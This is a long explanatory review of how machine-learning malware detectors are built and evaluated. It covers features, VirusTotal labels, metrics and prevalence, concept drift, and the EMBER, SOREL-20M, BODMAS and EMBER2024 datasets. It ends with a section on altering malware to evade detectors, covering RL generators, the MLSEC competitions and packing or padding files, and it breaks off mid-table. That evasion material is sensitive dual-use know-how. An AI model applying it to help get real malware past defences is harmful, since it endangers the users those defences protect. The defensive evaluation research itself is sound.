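# Testing machine-learning malware detectors on malware that antivirus products first missed

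## How learned malware detectors work and how they are scored

Malware is software that harms the people whose computers run it, by stealing their data, encrypting their files for ransom, or giving someone else control of the machine. A malware detector is a program that classifies files as malicious or benign. For decades, people wrote the classification rules by hand. To build a learned detector, developers instead collect many files that they already believe to be malicious or benign, and a training algorithm finds patterns that separate the two groups.

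Learned detectors score almost perfectly on standard test sets but much worse on some malware that matters in practice. EMBER2024, a dataset of 3.2 million files published in 2025, includes a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that about 70 antivirus products all missed at first. Understanding a detector's score on those files requires knowing what the detector takes in, who decided that the files were malicious, and what the score measures.

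### Signatures, heuristics and learning

The oldest method is the signature, a rule that recognises one small family of malware, often by a distinctive run of bytes. *Malicious Behavior Detection using Windows Audit Logs* (2015) reports that properly written signatures cause virtually no false alarms and detect 90% or more of common malware. But *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017) points out that a signature usually fails on a new program, even if that program does the same thing as an old one, and that millions of new malicious files arrive every day.

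Heuristics are looser rules that look for traits that are suspicious in general, not tied to one known family. Learned detectors work similarly, but the training algorithm chooses the traits and their weights. According to *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), commercial products combine these methods, using signatures to match known threats, and heuristics and machine learning to catch malware that is new or has changed too much for its old signature. A comparison between "machine learning" and "antivirus" therefore compares one learned detector with a group of products, some of which contain learned detectors themselves.

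Detectors also differ in whether they run the file. A static detector judges a file from its contents alone. A dynamic detector runs the program, usually inside a virtual machine, and records its behavior, such as which system functions it calls and which internet addresses it contacts. That evidence is more direct, but collecting it takes more computing, some malware behaves innocently when it detects an analysis environment, and the virtual machine may differ from the computer the malware was meant for. Static detection takes little computing and can stop a file before it runs. However, no static method can classify every possible program correctly, a theoretical result that *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) cites.

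Products often use the two methods in sequence. Bridges, Weber and colleagues (2023) followed that order in *AI ATAC 1*, their test of commercial detectors. They delivered each file to a fresh virtual machine, waited 90 seconds for a static verdict, then ran the file and waited again. Static detection removes the easier cases, so the files that remain are harder to detect and more unusual. In *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024), malware that fitted no known family made up 23.8% of the samples that static detection had left for behavioural detectors, compared with 4.8% of the samples from public collections. The challenge set also consists of files left after filtering, in this case by some 70 products.

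### From a Windows program to a score

Most files in the EMBER datasets are in the Portable Executable (PE) format, which Windows uses for programs and the shared libraries they load. A PE file starts with headers, which give the type of machine, the size of the code, the address where execution begins and the location of everything else. A table then lists the file's sections, which Microsoft describes as chunks of code or data that belong together. One section usually holds the program's code, and others hold its data and resources such as icons and menus. An import table names the functions that the program uses from Windows and other libraries, which gives some idea of what it can do. Many programs are also packed, meaning that their original code is compressed or encrypted inside a small program that restores it at run time. Packing hides much of the content from a static detector, though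 it may leave traces, such as the sections named UPX0 and UPX1 that the common packer UPX creates.

Most training algorithms need each file represented as a feature vector, a list of numbers whose length is the same for every file. The usual format comes from Anderson and Roth. Some of its numbers are simple measurements, such as the file's size, the number of functions it imports, or the number of web addresses in its text. Another 256 numbers record how often each possible byte value occurs. A further 256 combine byte values with entropy, a measure of how random the surrounding bytes look. Saxe and Berlin (2015) had introduced that combination in *Deep Neural Network Based Malware Detection Using Two Dimensional Binary Program Features* because it distinguishes a byte in ordinary machine code from the same byte in compressed data.

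Names are harder to represent as numbers, since a program may import any of a practically unlimited number of functions. The usual solution is the "hashing trick", in which a fixed formula assigns every name to one of a fixed number of slots and the vector records the contents of each slot. EMBER gives imported functions 1,024 slots. Two names sometimes share a slot, which makes them harder to distinguish during training. The first version of the format turned a file into 2,351 numbers. Version 3, which Joyce and colleagues introduced with EMBER2024, produces 2,568. Its additions include details of the file's digital signature and 88 features for errors and warnings that arise when software tries to parse the file. For formats other than PE, only the first 696 numbers carry information.

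The standard detector for these vectors is a set of boosted decision trees, which researchers train with a program called LightGBM. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about single numbers in the vector, such as whether the file is larger than a certain size or whether a certain slot is empty. Each path through the tree ends in a small positive or negative value. The detector adds up the values from all its trees and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. In boosting, the training algorithm builds the trees one after another and fits each new tree to the errors that remain after the earlier ones. Anderson and Roth used 100 trees with 31 end points each, which is a tiny model by modern standards.

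MalConv, the neural network that Raff and colleagues presented in 2017, reads a file's raw bytes, up to about two million of them, instead of using hand-made features. It replaces each byte with a short list of learned numbers, because byte 10 is no closer in meaning to byte 11 than to byte 200. Then 128 filters pass over the file in steps of 500 bytes, covering about 4,000 windows in a file of the maximum length. The network keeps only each filter's strongest response in the whole file, and its last layers turn those responses into a score. Discarding the position of each response makes sense because the parts of a PE file can be in almost any order without changing what the program does.

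When Anderson and Roth trained both detectors on the same files, MalConv, which learns its own features, performed slightly worse than the trees, even though learned features had worked best for images and speech. MalConv took ten days to train on two graphics processors, while the trees took three hours. Raw-byte detectors have improved since. Raff, Fleshman and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying Sequences of Extreme Length with Constant Memory Applied to Malware Detection*, removed the limit on file length with a successor, MalConv2, and *Bytes to Threats* (2026) describes a move towards Transformers, the architecture behind large language models. But Basciano, Farina and Monteleone (2026), in *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*, still treat LightGBM on EMBER features as the reference detector.

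### Where the labels come from

Researchers need to know which training and test files are malicious. Expert analysis of a single program can take a long time, so for datasets of this size they rely on VirusTotal, a website where anyone can submit a file. It scans the file with about 70 antivirus products, or engines, and reports each engine's verdict and its name for the threat. VirusTotal's *How it works* describes the service as an aggregator. It shares results with the companies behind the engines, which use them to improve their products, but gives no overall verdict. In an example from *MH-1M* (2025), which describes a large Android malware dataset, 34 of 72 engines flagged a file. The researcher must decide whether to label such a file malicious.

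The usual answer is to count. Zhu, Shi and colleagues, in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, surveyed 115 academic papers that used VirusTotal. In 50 of them a single detection was enough to make a file malicious. Nine papers set the threshold between two and four engines, and 15 asked for five or more. Nor do researchers agree on what to do with the files in the middle:

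| Work | Malicious | Benign | In between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saxe and Berlin | at least 30% of about 55 engines | no engine | discarded |
| Anderson and Roth | more than 40 engines | no engine | neither label |
| *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* | more than five engines | five or fewer | no such files |
| Joyce and colleagues | at least five unrelated engines | no engine, after a later re-scan | discarded |

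A high threshold causes some real malware to be labeled benign or left out of the dataset, while a low one causes benign files to be labeled malware when a few engines flag them by mistake. Discarding files with intermediate numbers of detections makes the labels more reliable but the test easier. Anderson and Roth acknowledged this about their own dataset, which they called "relatively 'easy'". In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) argue that researchers must not remove files with uncertain labels from test data.

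*Maat* (2020) points out that a threshold that works well one year may work badly a few years later, because VirusTotal adds and drops engines. The verdicts on a single file also change as vendors update their engines. Zhu and colleagues found groups of engines whose verdicts were strongly correlated, so five detections may not be five independent judgments. This is a good reason for EMBER2024's requirement that the engines be unrelated. They also note that the engines on VirusTotal differ from the desktop versions of the same products, so a desktop product may have detected a file that every engine on VirusTotal missed.

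Antivirus engines supply the labels, so the files labelled as malware in an ordinary dataset are those that engines can recognise by the time of the scan. A malicious file that every engine still misses counts as benign, so correctly flagging it counts against a learned detector as a false alarm.

### Hits, false alarms and prevalence

A detector gives each file a score and flags the files that score above a chosen threshold. The true positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of malicious files that the detector flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign files that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold catches more malware but also raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots TPR against FPR for all possible thresholds. The area under it, ROC AUC, is the chance that a random malicious file gets a higher score than a random benign one. A perfect detector has a ROC AUC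 of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

Neither rate tells a user how far to trust an alarm. That is precision, the share of flagged files that really are malicious, and it depends on prevalence, the share of malicious files among all the files in the test. If p is the prevalence, then a fraction p × TPR of all files are correct alarms and a fraction (1 − p) × FPR are false ones, so

precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

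A detector's precision depends on how many of the files it scans are malicious. Suppose a detector has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. In a test with 1,000 malicious and 1,000 benign files, it raises 900 correct alarms and 10 false ones, a precision of 99%. If it scans 1,000 malicious and 99,000 benign files instead, it raises 900 correct alarms and 990 false ones, and its precision drops to 48%. The second case is closer to real life. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (Nguyen, Raff and colleagues, 2021) cites a figure of about 80 benign files for every malicious one on a network. Datasets with equal numbers of both are common, and they greatly overstate the precision a detector would have in real use.

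The precision-recall curve plots precision against TPR for all thresholds, and PR AUC is the area under it. PR AUC depends on prevalence because precision does. A detector that guesses has equal TPR and FPR, so its precision equals the prevalence p and its PR AUC is about p, which is 0.5 on a balanced test but 0.02 on a test where one file in 50 is malicious. A PR AUC of 0.6 would be poor on the first test and far above chance on the second. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues show in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) that a change in prevalence can reverse the ranking of two detectors. They recommend that researchers always state the prevalence next to the PR AUC, or measure TPR and FPR and compute precision for whatever prevalence they care about.

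ROC AUC does not depend on prevalence, but it averages over all false positive rates, including ones that no user would tolerate. *On the impact of dataset size and class imbalance* (2022) warns that two detectors with the same ROC AUC can differ greatly at any one FPR. Saxe and Berlin's results show that detection at a low FPR can fall sharply while ROC AUC barely changes. When they split their files at random into training and test sets, their detector had a ROC AUC of 0.9996 and caught 95.2% of malware at an FPR of 0.1%. When they trained it on older files and tested it on newer ones, ROC AUC was still 0.9979, but the detector caught only 67.7% of malware at the same FPR.

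Even an FPR of 0.1% can produce many false alarms. Saxe and Berlin counted about five previously unseen programs per machine per day on their customers' networks. At that rate, an FPR of 0.1% means five false alarms a day for every 1,000 machines, or 5,000 a day for a million machines. Any of these might block a program that somebody needs for work. People who get too many false alarms stop using the detector or stop reading its warnings. Nguyen and colleagues put the limit for products in use at 0.1%, and preferably at 0.001% or less.

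Rates this low are hard to measure. With 100,000 benign test files, an FPR of 0.001% means one false positive. Many researchers also read the TPR off the test set's ROC curve at the desired FPR, which assumes they knew in advance which threshold would produce that FPR. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the threshold should be set on separate validation files, and found that using the test set could cause a relative error of 35% or more in the TPR. In 2026, Basciano and colleagues used separate validation files to set their main detector's threshold for an FPR of 1%, and got 1.45% on the test files.

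### Three meanings of robustness

People may mean different things when they call a malware detector "robust", and a detector can be robust in one sense and weak in another.

Concept drift is the change in malware and benign software that makes a trained detector less accurate over time. In the MalConv paper, Raff and colleagues attributed it to ordinary developers switching to new tools and libraries, and to malware authors changing their programs to avoid detection. To measure drift, researchers train a detector on older files and test it on newer ones. In one such experiment, Saxe and Berlin's detector lost more than a quarter of its detections, and they proposed retraining often.

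Robustness can also mean resistance to files altered to fool a particular detector. A generated adversarial sample is a malicious file that a program has changed so that a chosen detector classifies it as benign. The same file may not fool another detector. Arp and colleagues consider testing against such files mandatory in security research, and say the test should usually assume an adversary who studies the detector and adapts to it. More than half of the 30 papers they reviewed fell short, at least partly, in how they dealt with such attacks.

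The challenge set measures how well a detector does on malware that other detectors missed. Joyce and colleagues call these files "evasive", but they selected them by antivirus engines' verdicts, not by what the malware writers intended. Some of those writers may have worked hard to get past antivirus products, while others may simply have written something unusual. None of them needed to know about the detector under test, so a good score on the challenge set is no evidence that the detector would withstand an attacker who had studied it.

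## 2018 to 2023: standard test sets become too easy, and harder ones are tried

Before 2018, researchers had no large public dataset of both malicious and benign Windows programs, so most of them tested detectors on private files and could not compare results. Anderson and Roth attributed this to copyright law, which often forbids sharing benign programs, to VirusTotal's restrictions on publishing its engines' verdicts, and to the risk of handing out live malware. Without a common test, it was hard to notice a weak detector. The free Adobe Malware Classifier, for example, had been trained on about 100,000 malicious files and only 16,000 benign ones, mostly parts of Windows. When Anderson and Roth ran it on their test files, it flagged 53% of the benign ones as malicious.

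### EMBER and SOREL-20M

Anderson and Roth avoided the legal problem by publishing feature vectors and hashes (short codes that identify each file) instead of the files. Their dataset, which researchers now call EMBER2017, covers 1.1 million files. The training set has 300,000 each of malicious, benign and unlabeled files, and the test set has 100,000 each of malicious and benign files. The test files come from the last two months of 2017, after the training period.

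The baseline detector, a set of boosted trees with default settings, had a ROC AUC of 0.99911. It caught 92.99% of the malware at an FPR of 0.1%, and 98.2% at 1%. MalConv had a ROC AUC of 0.99821 and caught 92.2% and 97.3% at those rates. So even an untuned baseline left almost no room for improvement. In a later blog post about EMBER2024, the security company CrowdStrike wrote that this made it very difficult for researchers to show publicly that a new technique was better.

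Endgame, the company behind EMBER, deliberately made the next edition, EMBER2018, harder. Phil Roth described the changes in *EMBER Improvements* (2019), a talk at the CAMLIS security conference. Endgame chose the files from 2018 by a new process, removed the worst outliers and included fewer files with duplicate features. EMBER2018 covers a million files. Elastic, which later absorbed Endgame, warns researchers to be careful when they combine the two editions, because a difference between the years may come from how the files were selected rather than from the malware.

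The change had a modest effect. Joyce and colleagues report a ROC AUC of 0.996 for the EMBER2018 baseline. Nguyen and colleagues trained their own boosted trees on the same data and got 0.9855, presumably because they used different settings. That gap is larger than the one between the two editions' official baselines, so some of a dataset's apparent difficulty may come from how the detector was tuned.

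Harang and Rudd (2020) instead built a larger dataset, *SOREL-20M*. They called performance on EMBER "nearly saturated" and said its test set was too small to measure detection reliably at an FPR of 0.1% or below. SOREL-20M covers nearly 20 million files from the security companies Sophos and ReversingLabs, dated January 2017 to April 2019. They suggested splitting it by date into 12.7 million files for training, 2.5 million for validation and 4.2 million for testing. They also released 9.9 million of the malware files themselves, after changing two header fields so that the programs would not run.

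Joyce and colleagues give the ROC AUC of SOREL-20M's LightGBM baseline as 0.998. But when Nguyen and colleagues retested the models that Sophos had released, they got 0.9975 for the neural network and only 0.9805 for the boosted trees. They also averaged the scores of five copies of each model, set the thresholds on validation files, and measured how much malware each group caught:

| Target FPR | Neural networks | Boosted trees |
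|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.8% | 80.6% |
| 0.1% | 94.4% | 52.6% |
| 0.01% | 90.2% | 23.0% |
| 0.001% | 80.2% | 9.9% |

The figures for the trees are doubtful. Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues (2021) used the same released models in *BODMAS*, and the trees did slightly better than the network on SOREL-20M's validation files at an FPR of 0.1%. The validation files are only a few months older than the test files, too short a gap to explain such a large fall in the trees' detection rate. The networks' figures don't conflict in this way, but even the networks missed a fifth of the malware at the lowest FPR.

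### What a near-perfect score hides

On EMBER2017, the ROC AUCs of the trees and MalConv both round to 1.00 and differ by only 0.0009, but MalConv makes about twice as many ranking errors. If we pick one malicious and one benign file at random, MalConv ranks the pair wrongly about 18 times in 10,000 and the trees about 9 times.

A score for the whole ROC curve can also rank detectors in the wrong order for practical use. Nguyen and colleagues trained three kinds of detector on EMBER2018. The simplest, logistic regression, adds up weights for the short byte sequences that appear in a file. It had the highest accuracy, 94.15%, compared with 93.88% for boosted trees and 90.88% for MalConv, and its ROC AUC was slightly higher than MalConv's. The researchers then measured only the area under the part of the curve below an FPR of 0.1%, the range that products need. The largest possible area on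 their scale appears to be 0.1. The trees scored 0.054, MalConv 0.033 and logistic regression zero.

Chance also affects measurements at low FPRs. At an FPR of 0.1%, a detector raises 100 false alarms on EMBER's 100,000 benign test files, and that number could easily be 90 or 110 in another sample of the same size. Nguyen and colleagues consider a reported TPR unreliable if the size of the test set times the FPR is less than 100. If we count only benign files, EMBER just reaches that limit at 0.1%. SOREL-20M's 2.8 million benign test files allow measurements down to about 0.004%, which is not low enough for the 0.001% that vendors would like. Harang and Rudd reported that Sophos needed 3 to 4 million validation files before the ranking of its models became stable, but they published no data on this.

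Training involves chance too, because a neural network starts from random values. At an FPR of 0.001%, a single SOREL-20M network could be expected to catch 69% of the malware, while the average of five networks, identical except for their random starting values, caught 80%. A difference between one run of a new method and one run of an old one may therefore be due to chance, so Harang and Rudd advise training each model several times.

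The test set may also leave out the cases that matter most. A malware family is a group of programs that share an origin or much of their code. Nguyen and colleagues found that only 363 files in the EMBER2018 test set belonged to families that were absent from the training set. A detector that missed all of them would lose less than half a percentage point of TPR.

### Time order and class ratio

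Android malware researchers had found a different reason for high scores. Published detectors had F1 scores of up to 0.99. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low.) Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues argued in *TESSERACT* (2018, presented at a major security conference in 2019) that many of these results came from unrealistic tests. They collected 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, and re-ran two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid.

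Pendlebury and colleagues first tested two detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, with the usual method, ten-fold cross-validation. The researcher divides the apps into ten parts at random, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. DREBIN had an F1 of 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When both were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, DREBIN's F1 fell to 0.58 and MaMaDroid's to 0.32. Some of the difference may be due to cross-validation giving the detectors more apps to learn from. But time order clearly matters, and malware families are much of the reason. If old and new apps are mixed at random, the training set probably contains at least one member of every family in the test, whereas in real use some families do not exist yet when the developer trains the detector.

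A subtler mistake is to take benign and malicious apps from different periods. Android gains new functions over time, so if all the malware is older than the benign apps, a detector can score well just by recognizing which functions are new.

The share of malware in the test had an even larger effect. When DREBIN's training set was 90% malware, its F1 was 0.45 on a test with 10% malware and 0.94 on a test with 90%. For MaMaDroid, the scores were 0.30 and 0.96. Each detector caught the same share of the malicious apps in both tests, so the difference in F1 came entirely from precision.

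Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three rules for a fair test:

- Every training file must be older than every test file.
- In each period of the test, the malicious and benign files must come from the same time window.
- The share of malware in the test must be close to its share in real use.

The third rule applies only to the test set, so developers may train with whatever share of malware works best. The right share for the test depends on the setting. Estimates for Android apps ranged from 6% to 18.8% malware, while some studies of programs downloaded to desktop computers found that most of the files were malicious.

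To sum up a detector's performance over time, they introduced the "area under time". If f(x₁), f(x₂) and so on are the detector's scores in N successive periods, then

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(xₖ) + f(xₖ₊₁)] / 2, for k from 1 to N − 1

This is close to a simple average of the periods' scores, except that the first and last count half as much as the others. For F1 over 24 months, a deep neural network that used DREBIN's features scored 0.64, DREBIN itself 0.58, and MaMaDroid 0.32. MaMaDroid came last even though it had the best published result of the three. DREBIN was ahead of the network for the first few months, so a developer who retrained often might still prefer it. However, *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the paper, found in experiments that detectors may perform inconsistently over time even with retraining.

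EMBER and SOREL-20M already followed the first rule, at least in their recommended splits, which is one reason to doubt that mixed-up dates caused their near-perfect scores. Neither dataset was designed to match the share of malware in real use. Half of EMBER's test files and about a third of SOREL-20M's are malicious.

### BODMAS follows detectors month by month

By 2021 the newest files in these Windows datasets were two years old, and information about malware families was poor. One of the most common family names in EMBER was "high", which an automatic tool had apparently taken from the phrase "Malicious (High Confidence)" in antivirus reports. Yang and colleagues released BODMAS to fill both gaps. It has 57,293 malicious and 77,142 benign files, with the date each first appeared. The malware comes from a security company's database, covers August 2019 to September 2020, and belongs to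 581 families that the company's analysts helped identify. The feature vectors have the same format as EMBER's, so researchers can test older detectors on them directly.

Yang and colleagues trained boosted trees on EMBER, set the threshold for an FPR of 0.1%, and tested the detector on 12 successive months of BODMAS. F1 was 98.62% on EMBER's validation files. On BODMAS, it was 94.87% in the first month, rose to 97.76% in June 2020, and fell to 92.14% by September. Some of the initial drop may come from the change of source, since one company's malware may differ from a sample of VirusTotal's. The trees from SOREL-20M, which had far more training data, did better, with monthly F1 scores between 95.70% and 98.94%.

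False alarms were less predictable. In most months the detectors stayed close to the intended false positive rate of 0.1%, but in February 2020 the SOREL-20M trees and neural network flagged 4.82% and 6.68% of benign files, respectively. Benign software changes too, and a threshold that has worked for months can suddenly produce many more false alarms.

Retraining with a small number of recent files helped a lot. Each month, the researchers labeled 1% of the previous month's files, roughly 60 to 120, and added them to EMBER's training data. F1 then stayed above 97% every month.

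They also trained a detector only on files from before October 2019 and looked at which later malware it missed, separating families that were in the training data from families that were not. The detector missed less than 6% of the known families' files in every month. For new families the miss rate was 43.04% in October 2019, although it varied widely and was only 6.27% in June 2020. The arrival of new families therefore matters more than the passing of time, and a test with few new families may be easy even if all its files are recent.

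### Making a small test harder

Patel, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Small Effect Sizes in Malware Detection?*, built on this idea. Companies compare detectors on tens of millions of files, but university researchers often have only tens of thousands. For many datasets, getting the original files requires a VirusTotal license, which costs $400,000 a year. On a small, easy test, a real improvement is too small to distinguish from noise. SOREL-20M had dealt with this by adding files, while Patel and colleagues looked for combinations of malware families that would make a small test hard.

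They took benign files from EMBER2018 and malware from VirusShare, a free public collection, using 8,000 training files and 2,000 test files from each of the 184 most common families. For every family, they trained a separate MalConv detector on that family's training files and an equal number of benign ones, then measured its recall on all 184 families. In the resulting 184-by-184 matrix, the entry M[t, v] is the share of family v caught by the detector trained on family t. Training on some families barely helps a detector catch the others, and some families are hard to catch whatever the detector was trained on.

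The next step is a search for ten training families and ten test families, with no family in both groups. The researcher chooses a target recall τ, which was 0.9 for an easy split, 0.5 for a medium one and 0.25 for a hard one. Every combination of a chosen training family t and a chosen test family v must satisfy

|M[t, v] − τ| ≤ ε

where the margin ε starts at 0.05. The search program lists all pairs that meet this condition and draws from them at random. It adds a pair only if both families also meet the condition with all the families it has already chosen. If it cannot find ten of each within 1,000 attempts, it widens the margin by 0.05 and continues from where it was. Patel and colleagues made ten splits for each level of difficulty. With benign files included, each split has 160,000 training files and 40,000 test files.

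They then trained four detectors on these splits. One used sequences of six bytes, two were MalConv and an extended version called MalConvGCT, and the fourth used EMBER features with XGBoost, another program for boosted trees. These are the accuracies they reported, in percent:

| Split | XGBoost | Byte sequences | MalConvGCT | MalConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99.64 | 94.87 | 93.29 | 91.14 |
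| Easy | 99.08 | 79.48 | 83.43 | 85.88 |
| Medium | 90.80 | 66.06 | 61.51 | 63.81 |
| Hard | 72.80 | 58.52 | 33.49 | 44.73 |

XGBoost went from making almost no errors to misclassifying more than a quarter of the files. Its lead over the next-best detector grew from about 5 percentage points to 14. The ranking of the other detectors also changed, with MalConvGCT beating MalConv on the normal split but losing to it on all three new ones.

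The lowest accuracy figures, for MalConv and MalConvGCT on the hard splits, are below 50%. If half the files in a test are benign, a detector can get 50% accuracy by calling every file benign. Either these two models did worse than that, or some of the figures are actually recall, which the same paper uses in its graphs. Performance clearly fell overall, but the exact sizes of these two drops are uncertain.

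### Why a weaker detector chose the families

Patel and colleagues chose MalConv to measure difficulty, even though XGBoost was much more accurate. A hard test built with XGBoost would have consisted of whatever XGBoost handled worst. It would have been unfairly hard for an improved version of XGBoost, and it might have made a completely different detector look better than it was. The two detectors work from different inputs, so a split that is hard for both is more likely to be hard in general. Patel and colleagues also found that a matrix made with XGBoost looked almost the same as the one made with MalConv.

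The results support this only in part. From the normal to the hard split, MalConv lost 46 points and MalConvGCT 60, while the byte-sequence detector lost 36 and XGBoost 27. The detector used to choose the families and its close relative lost the most, which suggests that some of the difficulty was specific to them. Any test set made from one detector's failures may have this bias, and so may the EMBER2024 challenge set, which is made from the failures of antivirus engines.

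A simpler way to make a hard test would be to train on the families that generalize worst. Patel and colleagues tried this with the ten families whose detectors had the lowest average recall on other malware. The new detector caught nearly 100% of those ten families but almost no other malware, because each family was so distinctive that the detector could memorize it and treat everything unfamiliar as benign. Such a test is useless for comparing detectors, since all of them would miss almost everything.

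The opposite approach, training on the families that generalize best, did not produce a good easy test. Training on the best five gave an average recall of about 70%, but recall varied enormously from one test family to another. Using different numbers of families, up to 35, gave recall between 71% and 81% with no steady trend, so researchers could not set the difficulty by changing the number of families. Files that every detector catches or every detector misses add nothing to a comparison, so the search requires every pair of families, and not just the average, to be close to the target.

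These splits leave out new variants of known families, which are a large part of the malware a detector encounters in practice. They also cannot follow the time-order rule, because the public malware collections lack reliable dates, and their benign and malicious files come from different sources. Patel and colleagues showed that scores fall on these splits, but they did not show that the splits can reveal a known small improvement in a detector with fewer files. Lower scores are necessary for that but not sufficient.

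### What EMBER2024 changed

The older datasets are still in use. Joyce and colleagues counted more than 600 citations of the first EMBER paper, and *Self-Supervised Representations for Binary Program Clustering* (2026) treats EMBER as the de facto standard for static analysis of Windows programs. *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* (2026) uses EMBER, SOREL-20M and BODMAS together. But Elastic archived the original EMBER repository in April 2026, and the files in all three datasets are more than six years old.

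EMBER2024 replaced them with files from September 2023 to December 2024. Its creators include those of the original EMBER and two of the researchers behind the harder splits. It covers Android programs, Linux programs and PDF documents as well as Windows programs, with the same number of files from each week so that researchers can study drift. Like EMBER and SOREL-20M, it separates training and test files by date, and like EMBER it has equal numbers of malicious and benign files. Its challenge set is a small, difficult test like the one Patel and colleagues wanted, but it uses real malware that antivirus engines had missed.

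## 2018 to 2026: test sets made by altering malware

Patel and colleagues made a test harder by choosing which malware went into it. Other researchers make hard files, called adversarial samples, by altering malware that a detector already catches, usually with a program called a generator. They usually measure success by the evasion rate, the share of originally detected files that get past the detector after being altered.

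Researchers who alter malware know what the original file was, so they don't need antivirus engines to label the altered version, as long as it still works. They can compare a detector's verdicts on the same program before and after altering it, so differences in family, age or source can't explain a change in verdict. They can also repeat the attack on another detector with the same number of attempts.

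One wrong byte can stop a program from running, so generators use changes that should not affect what the program does, such as adding material it never uses, rewriting descriptive fields, or packing it. These changes can fool static detectors because those detectors rely heavily on a file's surface features. *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) reports that the classifier it examined consistently prioritized compiler traces, signs of packing, certificate details and embedded text.

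How well an attack works also depends on what the attacker can see. An attacker with a copy of a neural network can calculate which changes would lower the score it gives the malware. One who sees only scores has to experiment, and one who sees only a verdict of malicious or benign has the least information.

### The first reinforcement-learning study

Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018), who included both creators of the original EMBER, studied the case where an attacker sees only the detector's verdict in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Here each action was one change to a file, and the agent earned a reward only when the detector classified the file as benign. The agent could make up to ten changes per file and 50,000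 in total during training. The target detector was a set of boosted trees with a ROC AUC of 0.993 and an FPR of about 1%.

The researchers trained four agents on different collections of malware and tested each on 200 files that neither the agent nor the detector had seen. The agents' evasion rates ranged from 10% to 24%, compared with 9% to 23% when the changes were chosen at random. No agent beat random choice by more than three percentage points, or six files, so training had given the agents little advantage.

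Random changes worked even better than the agent's against some commercial engines. For the most general of the four collections, the median number of VirusTotal engines that detected a file fell from 54 of 65 to 26 after the agent's changes, and to 16 after random ones. Some of those engines may have been right not to flag the altered files, because such files don't always work. When Anderson and colleagues ran ten of their altered files in a virtual machine, two failed to run properly. Counting a file that no longer runs as a successful evasion inflates the evasion rate, because the file isn't a threat.

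Anderson and colleagues also tried to strengthen the detector by adding 1,543 altered ransomware files to its training data. The evasion rate on ransomware fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about eight files at most, but the agent had trained only against the old detector. The software that altered the files also left recognizable traces in them, so the detector may have learned to spot files altered by this software. They strongly advised other researchers to check for this.

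### Public competitions, 2019 to 2021

The next tests used human attackers. In 2019, Endgame and two partners invited contestants to alter 50 malicious files to get them past three open-source detectors: the EMBER trees, MalConv, and a variant of MalConv that could count only evidence of malice. The organizers ran the altered files in a sandbox, a closed environment for running suspicious programs, to check that they behaved as before. According to MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest*, about 70 people registered and 11 got at least one file past a detector. Two earned the maximum of 150 points by getting all 50 files past all three detectors.

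The detectors were not realistic products. Endgame explained in *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition* that it had adjusted their thresholds so that they caught all 50 original files. This made the two neural networks wrongly flag more than half of benign files, while the trees flagged less than 0.5%. Evasion rates alone would not reveal these false alarms, because every file in such a test is malicious, and a detector that called everything malware would have an evasion rate of zero.

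The 2020 competition dealt with this by adding a contest for defenders. Their detectors had to keep the FPR at or below 1%, catch at least 90% of ordinary malware and give a verdict within five seconds. The attackers again had 50 files and saw only verdicts, but the organizers published the details of one detector, a baseline that used EMBER features. CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020) reports about 60 registrations, two valid defenses and five people who got past at least one detector.

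*Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020) describes the winning defense, which combined several classifiers with checks for suspicious material in unused parts of a file and a memory of earlier malicious submissions. It raised an alarm if any component did. Of the working files that evaded at least one of the three detectors, 23% evaded this defense, 58% evaded the other team's defense and 94% evaded the baseline. These percentages cannot be compared with those of Anderson and colleagues, because the organizers left out files that evaded none of the detectors.

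Only one team got all 50 files past the winning defense, by hiding the malicious program completely from static analysis. Quiring and colleagues concluded that most attackers had relied on general malware expertise rather than attacking the learned model systematically. Such a competition therefore measures weaknesses in static analysis as much as in machine learning.

Checking that altered files still worked remained difficult. During the last five days of the 2020 competition, a software error made the system accept files that crashed. When CUJO AI corrected the results, the apparent winner lost first place.

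Six defenses qualified for the 2021 MLSEC contest, and no attacker achieved a perfect score against them. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) reports that the best detectors missed less than 0.2% of almost 90,000 submissions designed to evade them. That figure includes every failed attempt by every contestant, so it is a poor measure of the risk from a skilled attacker. The winning attackers achieved 196 evasions in only 600 checks by the six detectors, about one in three. They had also won the defenders' contest, and the organizers thought that knowing their own defense had helped them.

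### Later generators

Researchers kept improving the automatic methods of altering malware. *MERLIN* (2022) used two reinforcement-learning algorithms. The simpler one evaded the EMBER trees 67% of the time, and the other 74.2%. Against one commercial antivirus product, the rates were 30% and 70%. The simpler algorithm alone got every file past MalConv.

*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) collects results published by the developers of several other generators. MAB-Malware uses reinforcement learning and then removes unnecessary changes, which makes the file less likely to break. AMG focuses on producing files that work. MalwareTotal, the most recent of the three, learns which sequence of changes is most effective.

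| Generator | Evasion of open-source detectors | Evasion of commercial antivirus |
|---|---|---|
| MAB-Malware | 74–97% | 32–48% |
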